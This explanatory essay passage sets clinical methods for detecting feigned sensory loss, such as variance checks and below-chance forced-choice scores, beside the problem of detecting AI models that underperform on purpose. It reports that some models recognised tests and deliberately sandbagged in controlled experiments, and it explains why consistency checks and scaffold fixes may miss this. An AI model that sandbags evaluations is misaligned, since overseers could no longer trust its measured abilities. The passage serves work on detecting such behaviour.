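All the touch tests so far assume that people are trying. Someone claiming compensation for a work injury has a reason not to try, and an examiner cannot feel what the patient feels. *Small-Fiber Neuropathy* notes that sensory testing gives quantitative data only in theory, because it relies on the patient.

An obvious safeguard is to look for inconsistent answers, assuming that someone who makes up a threshold will not make up the same one twice. The evidence is mixed. In *Variance of sensory threshold measurements* (1994), researchers told healthy people to pretend that an injury had damaged their sense of feeling. The pretenders' readings varied more than those of honest healthy people and of patients with neuropathy. The paper suggests treating small variance as a sign that a result is trustworthy.

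Kucyi, Scheinman and Defrin (2015), in *Distinguishing Feigned from Sincere Performance in Psychophysical Pain Testing*, measured the temperatures at which 37 healthy people first reported warmth and pain, once when they answered honestly and once when they pretended to be in intense pain. Pretending raised the warmth thresholds and lowered the pain thresholds, but the answers were just as repeatable. A person can decide in advance how strong a sensation has to be before they report it and then stick to that rule, which looks the same to the examiner as an honest person with a real loss.

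Freeman, Chase and Risk (2003) concluded that quantitative sensory testing cannot distinguish feigned loss of feeling from sensory neuropathy. *Quantitative sensory testing* (2003), an assessment for the American Academy of Neurology, concluded that such testing was not useful for settling legal disputes, because malingering can influence the results. It also advised against diagnosing a disorder from sensory tests alone.

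Kucyi and colleagues had more success when they repeated the measurements with 24 other people and added a sensory interference to disturb their performance. Feigned pain thresholds then became more variable than honest ones, and the method detected feigning with 83% sensitivity and 84% specificity. That isn't accurate enough to accuse anyone, because if 10 of 100 claimants were feigning, the method would flag about eight of them and about 14 honest people. The feigners were also volunteers following instructions, whereas a real claimant might have practised.

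In a forced-choice test, someone who feels nothing has only about a 0.3% chance of getting 15 or fewer of 50 trials right, so a person who scores that low has almost certainly felt the vibration and avoided the correct post. But feigners can avoid such a low score by mixing right and wrong answers. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* studied this in feigned colour blindness, using a test of whether the sequence of right and wrong answers looks random. The test had some diagnostic value when there were enough trials, and the best number was perhaps 50 to 70. According to the paper, the method is less relevant where each trial concerns a unique piece of information, which is also true of most AI benchmarks.

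### Models that underperform and models that lack the right tools

AI models can also score below their ability on purpose. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that some models could recognise tests and had deliberately underperformed in controlled experiments. These experiments don't show how often models do this on ordinary benchmarks, but they do mean that a low score doesn't prove a model lacks an ability.

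A model's score can be too low simply because the tester has not given it what it needs. The prompt may be unclear, a tool may not work, or the model may run out of tokens. The participant who took the smartphone test with the phone on the floor had a similar problem, unrelated to their nerves or honesty.

METR tries to fix such problems before the main test. It runs each new model on a small development set of tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold and makes changes to prevent spurious failures. It then runs the model on the larger set used to estimate the time horizon, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. Keeping the two sets separate matters because a tester who kept adjusting the scaffold on the final tasks could fit it to those tasks.

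These steps protect well against poor tools but less well against deliberate underperformance, since a better scaffold won't necessarily change what the model is trying to do. If a new prompt raises the score, the tester learns that the model had the ability, but not why the first result didn't show it. The new prompt could have cleared up a misunderstanding or made the model more willing to try.

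Consistency is even weaker evidence of effort in a model than in a person. A person who is faking has to remember how much they pretended to feel last time. A model starts each run from the same weights and instructions, so if it underperforms in one run, it may underperform similarly in the next. GPT-5 failed every run of many of METR's tasks. Such results alone would look the same whether a model couldn't do the task or wasn't trying, though the records of what it did in each run might help distinguish the two.

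Checking for below-chance scores is the clinical test of honesty that carries over most directly to AI models, but it works only for questions with a fixed set of options. A model that gets nearly every true-or-false question wrong must have some information about the answers, although a faulty answer key could produce the same score. Sensory interference has no obvious equivalent for models, and distracting a model may not expose it the way distraction exposed the volunteers.

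The design of the feigning studies may be more useful than their statistics. Researchers can tell one copy of a frozen model to do its best and another to underperform, and measure how often a proposed check distinguishes them. If the check fails when researchers already know which copy is underperforming, it has little value on a model whose effort is in doubt. Even if the check works, the same caution applies as with volunteers, because a model that underperforms without being told to may do so differently.
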